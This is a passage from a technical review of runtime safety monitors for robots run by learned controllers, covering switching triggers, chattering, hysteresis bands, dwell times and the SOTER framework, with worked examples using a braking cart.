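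Those simulations used the same equations as the proof, and a look-ahead of one control period, 0.05 s, was sufficient. On the physical robot, the same look-ahead failed in every configuration, and the robot strayed between 5 and 11 m from its path. With ten periods, the robot still breached the limit three times when both backups were available. It stayed within the limit in every test only when the look-ahead was 15 periods, or 0.75 s. The model omits wheel slip and motor delays, so the team had to lengthen the look-ahead by trial and error, which restored some of the caution that the more exact regions had removed. The proof covers only the modelled robot, so the evidence that the real one stays within the limit comes from these tests.

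The learned controller, a neural network trained on human driving, was still in control most of the time. In three runs of an urban test track with a look-ahead of 12 periods, the monitor intervened once per run on average, never for more than 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. These figures exclude overrides at the start and end of the track, which the team attributes to breaks in the path data.

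Calculating the regions for one backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and the team compared 24 candidates to find the two it used. During the runs, a check took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, within a 50 ms control period.

### Calculating how long the learned controller can continue

A monitor can compute how much longer the backup will be able to recover, rather than whether it could recover now. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, build a tube of states around a trusted trajectory, such as a moderate line around a racetrack. From anywhere in the tube, the backup provably shrinks the robot's distance to that trajectory exponentially.

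Let *V* be half the square of this distance, and *E* its value at the edge of the tube. Under the learned controller, *V* is changing at a rate *R*, and *L* is a proven limit on how quickly *R* itself can change. The learned controller can certainly continue for

*h* = ( −*R* + √( *R*² + 2*L*(*E* − *V*) ) ) / *L*.

This is the same calculation as finding when an accelerating car will reach a line. Take *E* = 1, *V* = 0.5 and *L* = 2 per second squared. If the robot is moving outward and *V* is rising by 0.5 per second, *h* is 0.5 s, but if *V* is falling at that rate, *h* is 1 s. A robot that has already begun to correct itself gets twice as long. *T*(*v*) does not distinguish between the two cases.

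The tube also shows how much disturbance the backup can tolerate. If *r* is the tube's radius and the robot's distance from the center shrinks at rate γ, the backup pulls the robot inward from the edge at speed γ*r*. A disturbance that pushes outward no faster than this cannot force the robot out of the tube. A backup that converges faster can therefore tolerate more model error.

Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on simulated quadrotors among uncertain obstacles, where it outperformed filters based on control barrier functions. They also ran it on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain. The car repeatedly recovered from an aggressive line close to the limit of its grip, where tyre models are least reliable.

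After the switch, the guarantee requires an accurate model of only the backup. Before the switch, the look-ahead depends on *L*, which limits how abruptly the learned controller can change the robot's course. If the designers can prove only *L* = 8 in the example above, the half-second look-ahead falls to 0.3 s and the early switching returns. The system does little computation online because it only evaluates a distance formula and chooses one switching time, but building the tube beforehand requires a series of optimisations. The theory covers one switch to the backup and has no rule for switching back, so a needless override still significantly reduces performance.

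### Finding the trigger by learning

A rule based on the backup's recoverable set can forbid safe actions. For example, if the learned controller always turns into the side aisle when the cart is 0.8 m from the wall, letting it continue is safe, even though the backup could no longer stop the cart in time. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) also shows this with a counterexample.

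Miller and colleagues therefore search for the switching rule directly, using reinforcement learning, which improves a rule by trial and error. They give a reward for every step on which the learned controller is in charge, and the search looks for the rule with the highest total. This alone might produce a rule that allows an occasional crash in return for more time under the learned controller. To prevent this, the team changes the rewards so that any rule with a non-negative total must be safe. They prove that the best rule can depend on the current state alone.

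The penalty for a crash has to be large because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Suppose the learned controller earns 1 point per step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. The penalty for a crash at step 100 must be more than 173 points to outweigh what the controller has already earned. At step 1,000, it must be more than 2 million.

In simulations with aircraft, obstacles and vehicles that follow a leader, the learned rules let the learned controller run for significantly more time than existing methods did in most scenarios. Most of the computation happens during training, and the method needs no equations for the aircraft or the controllers.

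However, the safety guarantee is narrower than Simplex's. It applies to only one learned controller, in a model where each action has a predictable result. If developers retrain that controller, it may no longer turn into the aisle, so they have to find and check a new rule. Simplex would not require this.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* keeps the backup as the test and learns the robot's motion instead.

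This 2026 paper uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction, to estimate where the robot will go. The learned controller keeps control as long as the model predicts that the backup could return the robot to a verified region within a fixed number of steps. As data accumulate, measured uncertainty can replace a worst-case guess. If measurements showed that the cart's floor always allows at least 1.9 m/s² of braking, the trigger distance would fall from 2.36 m to 1.96 m. The guarantee still covers any learned controller, but it now allows a small probability of failure, ε. The method can also require a lot of computation, because doubling the data multiplies the work of fitting an exact Gaussian process by about eight.

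*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* adjusts the override trigger based on the filter's mistakes. A neural network estimates how safe the learned command is, and the filter places a range around the estimate. If the command might be unsafe given that range, the filter switches to a learned safe controller. In standard adaptive conformal inference, each mistake widens the range and each correct prediction narrows it. With a target error rate of 5%, a mistake widens the range 19 times as much as a correct prediction narrows it, so the two balance at one mistake in 20.

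These updates require almost no computation, but they guarantee only a limit on the long-run rate at which the range is wrong. The mistakes could still cluster in the few moments when the robot is in danger. The adaptive margins of Wu and colleagues likewise limit violations on average without ruling them out. The paper's tests used a simulated car and a standard set of simulated safety tasks.

### Replacing the latch with a deadline

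A controller that adapts to faults can look dangerous while it is adapting. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) studies a simulated spacecraft whose controller infers during flight which actuators have failed. The controller recovered from 97.8% of faults in which an actuator pushed the opposite way to its command, while a conventional controller with no knowledge of the fault never recovered. Until the adaptive controller identifies the fault, the craft may turn the wrong way. A latching monitor that puts the craft into safe mode at the first breach can therefore override a controller that was about to recover.

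Shojaei's alternative gives the controller a deadline for recovery, set by *split conformal calibration*. In general, engineers using this method record how long recovery takes in trial runs kept apart from training, then choose a time that most of them meet. For example, if they record 99 recoveries and choose the 95th shortest time, a new recovery from the same range of conditions has at most a 5% chance of overrunning. With such a deadline and a monitor that accounted for the adaptation, the spacecraft's controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the monitor still caught failures to recover. Comparing a clock with the stored deadline at run time takes almost no computation.

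The statistical guarantee applies only to faults like those in the calibration runs. When Shojaei tested faults beyond the original training range, even a retrained controller recovered from only 57–67% of them. A deadline also allows a temporary breach, which is acceptable for a spacecraft pointing in the wrong direction but not for a cart about to hit a wall. At 2 m/s, a half-second grace period means the cart's override must trigger 1 m farther from the wall.

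Engineers can instead derive the deadline from a proof, but the result may be much longer than a recovery needs. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) gives an example in which a system with an adaptive controller starts outside the safe set. The proven upper bound on the time to enter the set is 2.324 s, but the system took only 0.528 s. A monitor that used the proven bound would never interrupt a recovery that satisfied the proof's assumptions, but if a recovery failed, it would wait more than four times as long as this successful one took before acting. In the same example, a simpler controller without a safety margin brought the system into the safe set after 0.707 s, but the system then left again. A monitor that checked only for entry would have counted this as a recovery, so the monitor also has to check that the robot stays inside.

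## Why does control flip back and forth between the two controllers?

Overrides often repeat because an override changes the robot's speed or position but leaves the learned controller's goal unchanged. When the learned controller resumes, it usually steers the robot straight back to the boundary, and the monitor takes over again.

### One threshold for both directions

The simplest monitors use the same test to switch to the backup controller and to switch back to the learned one. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a rule of this kind, which predicts one step ahead under the learned command at every check. The learned controller therefore regains control at the first check its command passes.

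Suppose the cart's monitor compares the distance to the wall, *d*, with the trigger distance *T*(*v*), and lets the learned controller drive whenever the safety margin *d* − *T*(*v*) is positive. Multiplied out, *T*(*v*) is *v*²/4 + 0.4*v* + 0.08. When the cart accelerates at *a*, the margin changes at the rate

−*v* − (*v*/2 + 0.4) × *a*.

The first term comes from the cart's approach to the wall, and the second from the change in trigger distance as the cart's speed changes. Under full braking, *a* is −2 m/s², so the terms in *v* cancel and the margin grows at 0.8 m/s at any speed. Under full acceleration, the margin shrinks at 2*v* + 0.8 m/s. Each controller therefore moves the cart toward the side of the threshold where the other takes over.

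The table follows the cart from a speed of 1 m/s, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

| Time | Speed | Distance to wall | Trigger distance | Margin | In charge until next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.73 m | +0.02 m | Learned |
| 0.1 s | 1.2 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.92 m | −0.28 m | Backup |
| 0.2 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.53 m | 0.73 m | −0.20 m | Backup |
| 0.3 s | 0.8 m/s | 0.44 m | 0.56 m | −0.12 m | Backup |
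| 0.4 s | 0.6 m/s | 0.37 m | 0.41 m | −0.04 m | Backup |
| 0.5 s | 0.4 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.28 m | +0.04 m | Learned |
| 0.6 s | 0.6 m/s | 0.27 m | 0.41 m | −0.14 m | Backup |
| 0.7 s | 0.4 m/s | 0.22 m | 0.28 m | −0.06 m | Backup |
| 0.8 s | 0.2 m/s | 0.19 m | 0.17 m | +0.02 m | Learned |
| 0.9 s | 0.4 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.28 m | −0.12 m | Backup |

At 1 m/s, one interval of acceleration uses up 0.30 m of margin and one interval of braking restores only 0.08 m, so the backup must brake for four intervals to undo one interval of acceleration. The imbalance shrinks as the cart slows. From 1.1 s onward, the cart starts and stops at alternate checks, and at 1.5 s it comes to rest 0.08 m from the wall with a margin of exactly zero. The cart is never in danger, since even at 1.2 m/s it needs only 0.36 m to stop and has 0.64 m available.

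At 1 m/s, steady braking at about 1.1 m/s² would have done the same job by keeping the margin constant. This monitor can't command that, because it can only choose between the learned controller's full acceleration and the backup's full braking. Instead, it achieves roughly that braking rate on average by putting the learned controller in charge about 22% of the time.

Chattering can occur only if the system can return control to the learned controller, so the original Simplex design, in which the backup kept control forever, could not chatter. Jäger and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to switches between their two backups. During a recovery, the monitor may switch only to a backup that recovers faster, so it soon runs out of possible switches.

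### Noise in the measurements

The cart chatters because both controllers push it toward the threshold. Sensor noise can cause chattering even when both controllers push away from it.

*A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) gives an example in which a point moves along a line and has to settle at either −1 or +1. A separate controller drives the point toward each goal, and every 0.05 s a supervisor selects the controller with the higher predicted reward. Between the goals, this is the controller for the nearer one. Without noise, the point moves away from the midpoint and reaches a goal. The experiment then added a measurement error of 0.3 that changed sign at every sample. With this error, a point just left of the midpoint can appear to be on the right, so the supervisor selects the controller for +1. By the next sample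 the point has crossed the midpoint, but the error has changed sign and the point appears to be on the left, so the supervisor switches to the controller for −1. Points that started near the middle never reached either goal.

The example involves two task controllers and no backup, but a monitor that compares a noisy measurement with a threshold has the same weakness. The error pattern is a worst case, which de Priester and Sanfelice compare to an adversary trying to induce chattering. Random errors would probably let the point escape sooner. But in a two-dimensional version with four goals, the same selection rule chattered from at least one starting point even with perfect measurements.

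### Disturbances that come and go

A disturbance such as wind can also push a robot back and forth across a threshold. Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, worked out when this happens. Their controller has a performance mode, which allows any command, and a safety mode, which takes over at the edge of a precomputed safe region. The safety mode's command is just strong enough to counter the worst disturbance that the designers allowed for. They distinguish three cases:

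- If the disturbance is always at its worst and the arithmetic is exact, the push and the safety command cancel. The system moves along the edge without crossing it, and control doesn't chatter.
- If the arithmetic is inexact, as on any real computer, small rounding errors knock the state back and forth across the edge, and control will probably chatter.
- If the disturbance alternates between pushing outward and inward, it can force control to switch as fast as the disturbance itself changes.

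Because of the third case, milder conditions can cause more chattering than the worst conditions. Suppose the cart's monitor has no delays to account for but assumes a dusty floor, where full braking slows the cart at only 1.5 m/s². Its trigger distance is then *v*²/3. On dust, full braking keeps the margin constant, so the backup stays in control until the cart stops. On a clean patch, full braking slows the cart at 2 m/s², and the margin grows at a third of the cart's speed. Control then returns to the learned controller, which accelerates and uses up the new margin.

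Kaynama and colleagues propose blending the two commands as the system nears the edge. Let φ be 0 at the centre of the safe region and 1 at its edge. The system receives

(1 − β) × learned command + β × safety command,

where β is 0 until φ reaches a chosen value α, and then rises in a straight line to 1 at the edge. With α = 0.9, a system at φ = 0.95 receives an equal mixture of the two commands. By the time the safety mode takes over, the blend already consists entirely of its command, so the handover causes no jump. In their analysis, the system approaches the edge ever more slowly without reaching it, and a disturbance that weakens only moves it farther inside.

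In a simulation of a quadrotor with 12 state variables and random wind, a standard controller without the safety mode exceeded the flight limits after 1.8 s. With the safety mode and the blend, the quadrotor stayed within them for the full 2 s that the precomputed sets covered, and the blend prevented most of the chattering. The team calls the blend a heuristic, and like other blends it intervenes earlier than safety requires.

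Jäger and colleagues (2026) add that two conflicting commands in a blend can cancel out. If the learned controller commands 2 m/s² forward and the backup commands 2 m/s² of braking, an equal mixture gives zero acceleration, so a cart standing still at that point would stay there.

### Checking intervals and Zeno behaviour

The interval between checks determines how large and how frequent the swings are. The learned controller keeps control for a whole interval after the margin runs out, so the cart in the table overshoots to −0.28 m. With the same trigger distances and a check every 0.01 s, each burst of acceleration would add 0.02 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, but at around 1 m/s the cart would switch about 44 times a second instead of 4. With a check every millisecond, it would switch about 440 times a second.

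In a mathematical model where the monitor checks continuously, there is no limit to how many times control can switch. *A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems* (2015) defines *Zeno behaviour* as infinitely many switches where the times between them add up to a finite total. Similarly, if an idealised ball's first bounce lasts 1 s and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before, the ball completes infinitely many bounces in 2 s. Kaynama and colleagues use "chattering" only for switching that is frequent but finite.

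*On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) points out that real physical systems never show Zeno behaviour, which arises only from the abstractions in a model. Many analyses assume that it doesn't occur. On a robot, the monitor runs on a clock and can switch at most once per check, so the cart never exceeds ten switches a second. But the clock doesn't remove the cause, so a robot whose model has this problem will chatter at a rate set by its clock, and a faster computer can make it chatter faster.

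### What rapid switching damages

Rapid reversals are hard on motors and brakes. Kaynama and colleagues and Jäger and colleagues (2026) both warn of this as a general consequence, but neither group measured any wear.

The effect on progress is easier to see. The learned controller controls the cart in only three of the table's ten intervals, and the points near the middle of de Priester and Sanfelice's line never reach a destination. Chattering also occurs on real hardware. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small drone toward a position limit under a standard correcting filter, the drone swung back and forth near the limit by an average of 16.3 cm.

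Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain. Engineers usually build the safety system's model from recordings of how the robot responds to commands, and they use the same kind of data to estimate an upper bound on the model's error. If those recordings contain no rapid reversals, the bound and the guarantee that depends on it may not hold when the command reverses several times a second.

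For example, suppose the cart's brakes take 0.2 s to build up to full force. An engineer who timed full stops from 2 m/s would measure 1.1 s instead of the ideal 1.0 s, and might reasonably ignore the difference. But if the brakes are on for only 0.1 s at a time, they reach at most half force, and each burst removes 0.05 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. A model that looked accurate for full stops would overestimate the effect of these bursts by a factor of four.

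### Two stable controllers can form an unstable system

A controller is *stable* if it brings the robot back to its intended path or position after a disturbance. Switching between two stable controllers can be unstable, even in a perfect model.

Suppose a robot has a position error *x* and a heading error *y*, in suitable units. At each step, controller A removes the position error by turning, which leaves a heading error of 2*x*. Controller B removes the heading error by moving sideways, which leaves a position error of 2*y*. Either controller alone brings both errors to zero within two steps. Now start with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, and alternate between them:

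| Step | Controller | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 16 | 0 |

The error doubles at every step because each controller hands over control just after creating the error that the other amplifies. If each controller kept control for two steps, both errors would fall to zero.

More generally, for any finite set of stable linear systems, there is a minimum dwell time that makes switching among them stable, according to a theorem by Geromel and Colaneri presented in the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024). *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (2014) notes that as this minimum shrinks to zero, the guarantee has to cover every switching pattern, including patterns like the one in the table. Conversely, a system can be stable even if some or all of the controllers it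 switches between are unstable, according to *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021).

The theorem requires every controller to be stable, so it is not enough to answer the question for a robot with a learned controller. Jäger and colleagues (2025) point out that the Simplex architecture guarantees stability only for the backup, and that the learned controller may actively destabilise the robot. They also distinguish stability from safety, since a robot can follow its path stably and still hit something while it oscillates. If the model is accurate, the Simplex safety proof still guarantees that the robot stays inside the recoverable set even if its oscillations grow, but it doesn't rule out the robot swinging from one side of the set to the other indefinitely.

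## How do hysteresis bands and dwell times stop the flipping, and what do they cost?

Engineers usually stop the chattering that a single threshold causes by adding a *hysteresis band* or a minimum *dwell time*. A hysteresis band puts the return threshold some distance from the trigger threshold, as when a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. A minimum dwell time keeps a controller in charge for a set period after each switch.

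### What a band guarantees

Suppose the backup takes over when the safety margin falls to zero, and the learned controller resumes when the margin reaches *h*. The margin then has to cross the whole band between switches. If it never changes by more than *L* per second, each controller keeps control for at least *h*/*L* seconds.

The cart's margin falls fastest, at 4.8 m/s, when the cart is accelerating and has almost reached 2 m/s. A band of 0.4 m therefore guarantees the learned controller only 0.083 s of control, less than the 0.1 s between checks. The backup then needs half a second to cross the band, because full braking restores the margin at only 0.8 m/s. A full cycle of two switches takes at least 0.58 s, so the cart can switch at most 3.4 times a second instead of ten.

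The band must also be wider than the swing that noise causes in the measured margin. If the cart's measured position can be wrong by 0.1 m either way, the measured margin can swing by 0.2 m while the cart stands still. With a band of 0.15 m, this noise alone could switch control back and forth. With a band of 0.4 m, the true margin has to change by at least 0.2 m between switches, so the noise halves the guaranteed time between switches.

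### When the band is too wide

Too wide a hysteresis band can replace chattering with deadlock, because braking restores the cart's margin only while the cart is moving. From speed *v*, the cart brakes for *v*/2 seconds and gains 0.4*v* metres of margin, so a stop from 2 m/s gains 0.8 m. If the band is 0.9 m wide, the cart stops 0.88 m from the wall with a margin of 0.8 m, which is too small for the monitor to return control. The cart then stays there, even though the learned controller could safely creep forward.

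The widest usable band shrinks as the cart slows down. A stop from 0.5 m/s adds only 0.2 m of margin, which is no more than the swing of the noise. Below that speed, no band is both wide enough to keep noise from causing switches and narrow enough for the cart to cross reliably. Late checks make this worse, because a cart accelerating from 1.8 to 2 m/s can lose 0.46 m of margin before the monitor's next check. It may then come to rest with a margin of 0.34 m instead of 0.8 m.

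The table shows how a cart behaves under different return rules. The cart has accurate sensors and starts 0.75 m from the wall at 1 m/s, with its learned controller in charge.

| Return rule | Switches | Time until it stops for good | Final distance from wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No band | 9 | 1.5 s | 0.08 m |
| Band of 0.1 m | 5 | 1.3 s | 0.14 m |
| Band of 0.3 m | 1 | 0.7 s | 0.28 m |
| No band, but the backup keeps control for at least 0.5 s | 11 | 3.3 s | 0.08 m |

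The 0.1 m band nearly halves the switching and still lets the cart reach a shelf 0.15 m from the wall. The 0.3 m band stops the chattering completely, but the cart never reaches that shelf.

The dwell time in the last row reduces the rate of switching from about six times a second to about three, but the cart takes more than twice as long and switches more often in total. A timer doesn't strand the cart early as a wide band does, because it doesn't require the cart to gain any particular margin, but it also doesn't address the cause of the chattering.

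### Why a dwell time may delay the return but not the trigger

Keeping the backup in charge for longer is always safe, because the backup can by definition keep the robot safe indefinitely. The only downside is lost time. A minimum dwell time for the learned controller is dangerous, because it keeps that controller in charge even after the monitor's trigger fires.

Suppose the learned controller regains control at 1 m/s, 1 m from the wall, and the monitor has to leave it in charge for 0.5 s. In that time, the cart can accelerate to 2 m/s and cover 0.75 m. It then needs 1 m to stop but has only 0.25 m left.

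Designers can still guarantee the learned controller a minimum turn, but the return rule must then restore control only in states from which nothing the controller does during that turn could make the robot unrecoverable. This takes a lot of room. In one second, a stationary cart can travel 1 m toward the wall and reach 2 m/s, where its trigger distance is 1.88 m. To guarantee one second of uninterrupted control, the monitor would therefore have to wait until the cart was 2.88 m from the wall. A cart that the backup has just stopped from 2 m/s may be only 0.88 m away, and braking can't move it farther from the wall.

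### How SOTER returns control

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, set out conditions under which a monitor can safely return control to the learned controller and is certain to do so eventually. In this programming framework for robots, the programmer supplies the two controllers, a checking period Δ, the recoverable set and a smaller *safer set*, and the compiler generates the monitor. At every check, the monitor applies these rules:

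- If the learned controller is in charge, switch to the backup if any possible commands could take the robot out of the recoverable set within 2Δ.
- If the backup is in charge, switch to the learned controller if the robot is in the safer set.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

The two-period look-ahead and the cart's trigger distance, *T*(*v*), both allow for the wait until the next check and the time the backup needs to act.

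The design has to meet four main conditions:

- *Timing*: both controllers run at least once per period.
- *Safety*: under the backup, the robot never leaves the recoverable set.
- *Guaranteed return*: from every state in the recoverable set, the backup eventually brings the robot into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ. A shorter visit could fall between two checks.
- *No immediate re-triggering*: from the safer set, no commands can take the robot out of the recoverable set within 2Δ.

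The guaranteed return is needed only for performance, not for the safety proof. The cart doesn't meet this demanding condition. A cart standing 0.05 m from the wall is safe, but two intervals of acceleration would make a collision unavoidable, so that state can't belong to the safer set. Braking can't move the cart out of that state, but a backup that could reverse would solve the problem.

The condition on re-triggering guarantees only that the trigger is off when control returns, and the trigger may come on at the next check. *T*(*v*) is SOTER's two-period trigger worked out for the cart, so the no-band cart in the table satisfies this condition and still switches nine times. To prevent chattering, the programmer has to make the safer set smaller than the condition requires.

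Desai and colleagues used no hysteresis band for their drone's collision avoidance. They chose the largest safer set that the condition allows, which contains exactly the states where the trigger is off. Their battery monitor has a wide band. Its backup lands the drone when the remaining charge, minus the most the drone could use in 2Δ, might not cover a landing from maximum height. Control returns only when the charge is above 85%.

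Choosing Δ involves a similar trade-off. A long period moves both thresholds away from the obstacle and gives the backup more of the workspace. For the cart at 2 m/s, raising Δ from 0.1 s to 0.2 s increases the trigger distance from 1.88 m to 2.92 m. A short period with a large safer set keeps the learned controller in charge for longer, but Desai and colleagues warn that it may cause more switching. They leave the choice to the programmer.

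*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version and shows the effect on a simulated drone exploring a walled 5 × 5 grid. The drone stayed farther from the walls when the monitor checked two upcoming waypoints (Δ = 2) than when it checked one (Δ = 1). The backup in this version flies the drone back to the middle of the workspace, so it can recover far more margin than a backup that only stops.

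### What SOTER's tests found

Desai and colleagues timed a drone flying between four points. The flight took 10 s on average with only the unverified controller, which sometimes flew the drone into obstacles, and 24 s with only the backup. With SOTER switching between the two, it took 14 s, 40% longer than with the unverified controller alone.

They also ran 104 hours of simulation, in which a drone flew about 1,500 km between random points in a model city. The backups took control 109 times, or about once every 57 minutes, and the unverified controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. This suggests a much smaller performance loss than in the timed flights, but the two tests are not directly comparable. In one of the timed flights, the backup took over several times on a short course. Neither test measured chattering directly, for example by recording how quickly the command changed.

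The simulated drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every case, the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer didn't run the backup in time. This broke the timing condition, so the proof no longer applied. The software used ordinary operating-system timers. Desai and colleagues believe, but had not yet tested, that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. A hysteresis band would not have helped, because the fault occurred after the decision to switch.

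### How long a stable system has to wait

To calculate how long stable controllers must stay in charge for the whole system to be stable, control theorists give each controller an energy function, which measures how far the robot is from its target. While a controller is in charge, its own energy function decays exponentially at a rate of at least λ. The functions weigh errors differently, so the energy can jump by a factor of up to μ when control switches. Over a turn of τ seconds, including the switch, the energy is multiplied by at most

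μ × *e*^(−λτ).

This factor is less than 1, so the energy shrinks from turn to turn, if

τ > ln μ / λ.

Some turns can be shorter than this, as long as τ is the *average dwell time*, meaning the number of switches in any period of length *t* is at most *N*₀ + *t*/τ. The constant *N*₀ allows for short bursts of switching. This helps a safety monitor, which can't extend the learned controller's turns but can make up for short ones by keeping the backup in control for longer.

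Kloos and Majumdar (2013), in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, used this result to build a monitor that counts steps to decide when to return control to a new, unverified controller. A safety rule determines when the backup takes over. The simpler version of the monitor then always waits the same number of steps before returning control. The adaptive version also counts how many steps the new controller ran, and waits less after a long run.

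In the first example, λ is 0.02 and μ is 2, so the average dwell time has to exceed ln 2 / 0.02 = 34.7 time units, or 45 steps. When the monitor considered only safety, the new controller was in charge 75% of the time, but the system was unstable. The adaptive rule made the system stable but cut the new controller's share to 6%. A better counting rule could not have raised that share much, because the safety rule ended each of the new controller's turns within seven steps. One turn by each controller had to take 90 steps in total on average, so the new controller's share could not exceed 7/90, or 7.8%.

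The dwell time held back the new controller far less in a second example, a simulated bicycle. Its controllers reduce errors much faster, with λ at about 17.9 per second, and Kloos and Majumdar set the average dwell time at 27 ms. Disturbances came every 0.2 to 1 s. The new controller was in charge 71–82% of the time, more than 99% of the time that safety allowed. One reservation is that the formula gives 54 ms for the printed values of λ and μ, twice the dwell time they used. The bicycle still stayed safe and stabilised.

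The examples suggest that a dwell time reduces performance only slightly if the controllers settle quickly compared with the time between disturbances. If they settle slowly, the backup may have to be in control nearly all the time to keep the system stable.

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a similar rule for systems that run in discrete steps. Its algorithm learns which of several controllers performs best, and a filter keeps each one in charge for at least τ steps, where

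τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

Here κ limits how much a controller can amplify an error at first, and ρ is the factor by which the error then shrinks at each step. If κ is 4 and ρ is 0.9, each controller must stay active for at least 14 steps. The state then remains bounded whatever sequence of controllers the learning algorithm proposes. However, the filter delays every switch, so a safety monitor could not use it unless the override were exempt from the delay.

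Jäger and colleagues (2026) note that switching is stable if the active energy decreases at every switch, so a monitor could wait for that decrease instead of a fixed time. This could shorten the wait when the robot recovers quickly.

All these guarantees require stable controllers, and a learned controller may not be stable. A controller that keeps adapting adds another difficulty, because adaptation and switching can each be harmless alone but destabilise a system together, as Eslami and Yu (2026) point out in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. Their stability conditions therefore link the speed of adaptation to the frequency of switching and the length of delays.

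### Waiting until the risk has stayed low

A return rule can combine a threshold with a timer by requiring the robot to stay safe for some time before the learned controller resumes. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) adds such a rule to a behaviour tree, a structure that selects which of a robot's controllers runs. In this design, the learned controller runs only while the conditions "Time OK" and "Risk OK" both hold. If the risk is too high, another controller reduces it. When the time limit expires, a trusted controller finishes the task.

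To prevent chattering, the design also requires "Risk OK for T seconds" before the learned controller resumes. A counter rises while the risk is acceptable, resets to zero as soon as it isn't, and must be full before control returns. The rule delays only this return, and the trigger still acts immediately.

Sprague and Ögren prove that the robot still completes its task under this rule. The risk-reducing controller gets some of the learned controller's time, but the time limit applies to both, so the trusted controller eventually takes over however much time the robot has lost to waiting or switching. The proof assumes that the trusted controller can finish the task from wherever the others leave the robot, so a backup that only brakes would not be enough for the cart.

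Noise makes the wait longer than T. Suppose each check by the cart's monitor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a risk. If T is 0.5 s, the monitor needs five clear checks in a row, which takes about 0.6 s on average. If T is 2 s, it needs 20 in a row, which takes about 3.6 s on average.

### Predicting whether the trigger will stay off

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, adjust the band to the current rate of change. Their monitor uses a barrier certificate, a function *b* of the state that is negative in unsafe states and that the backup provably keeps from becoming negative. If η is the time between checks, control returns when

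*b* ≥ *m* × η × |rate of change of *b*|

and the state is far enough from its operating limits. The aim is for the trigger to stay off for at least *m* checks, with *m* greater than 1.

If the cart used its margin as *b*, this rule would prevent the deadlock that a wide band causes. When the cart stops, its margin stops changing, so the required value falls to zero and the learned controller can resume. But the rule measures the rate of change under the backup, and the learned controller may use up the margin much faster. With *m* = 4, the learned controller takes over from the braking backup at a margin of 0.32 m. If the cart is moving at 1 m/s and accelerates, the trigger fires at the second check, not after the fourth.

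Damare and colleagues call the return rule a heuristic, and they can accept wrong predictions because the rule doesn't affect safety. They note that using the highest possible rate of change would guarantee *m* quiet checks but might keep the backup in control longer than necessary. For the cart, this would require a margin of 4 × 0.1 × 4.8 = 1.92 m. Braking can never add that much margin, so the cart would stay stopped.

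They tested the rule on a neural network that controls the voltage of solar panels in a simulated power grid, with a check every 3.2 ms. To make the trigger fire, they had to search for inputs that caused the network to make errors. In the simplest grid, the backup kept control for an average of 7, 11 and 16 checks with *m* set to 2, 3 and 4. Control returned to the network in every case. The longest average wait was only about 51 ms, but a robot that has to slow down and speed up again would lose far more time.

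De Priester and Sanfelice use prediction to set the dwell time. At each switch, their supervisor simulates the newly selected controller with a noise-free model. The dwell time is how long the simulation runs before another controller's predicted reward would be better by a set fraction, such as 10%, with a maximum of 0.5 s. When the timer expires, the supervisor switches only if another controller then has the highest predicted reward.

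With the new supervisor, the point that had chattered between goals at −1 and +1 under a measurement error of 0.3 reached a goal from every start tested. The maximum dwell time has to be long enough for the point to move farther than the measurement error. From the midpoint, it travels 0.39 in half a second, so an error of 0.3 can no longer make it appear to be on the other side of the midpoint.

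De Priester and Sanfelice also tried a fixed dwell time of 0.5 s in a two-dimensional test with four goals and a measurement error of 0.1 in each direction. The system reached a goal from most starting points, but sometimes became trapped between regions where different controllers were best. With the predicted dwell time, it reached a goal from every starting point. So a fixed timer can slow the switching without ending it, as it does for the cart.

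Their proof guarantees that the supervisor tolerates some noise, but it doesn't show that it tolerates enough for a particular robot. The prediction also needs a model and computing time. The supervisor chooses between controllers that all lead to a goal, so keeping the wrong one for half a second does little harm. In a safety monitor, the same prediction could set how long the backup stays in charge, but the trigger would still need to be able to end the learned controller's turn at any check.

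## Do filters that correct the command, instead of switching controllers, avoid these problems?

Hysteresis bands and dwell times slow the alternation between two commands, but the monitor can still issue only those two. A correcting filter can command the steady, moderate braking that the cart needed. This removes one cause of chattering, but filters can still chatter for other reasons, and the drone that swung by 16.3 cm near its position limit was using a filter.

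### How a control barrier function filter works

At each check, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Let *h* be the control barrier function. Among all commands *u*, the filter finds the one that minimises

‖*u* − learned command‖²

while satisfying

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*.

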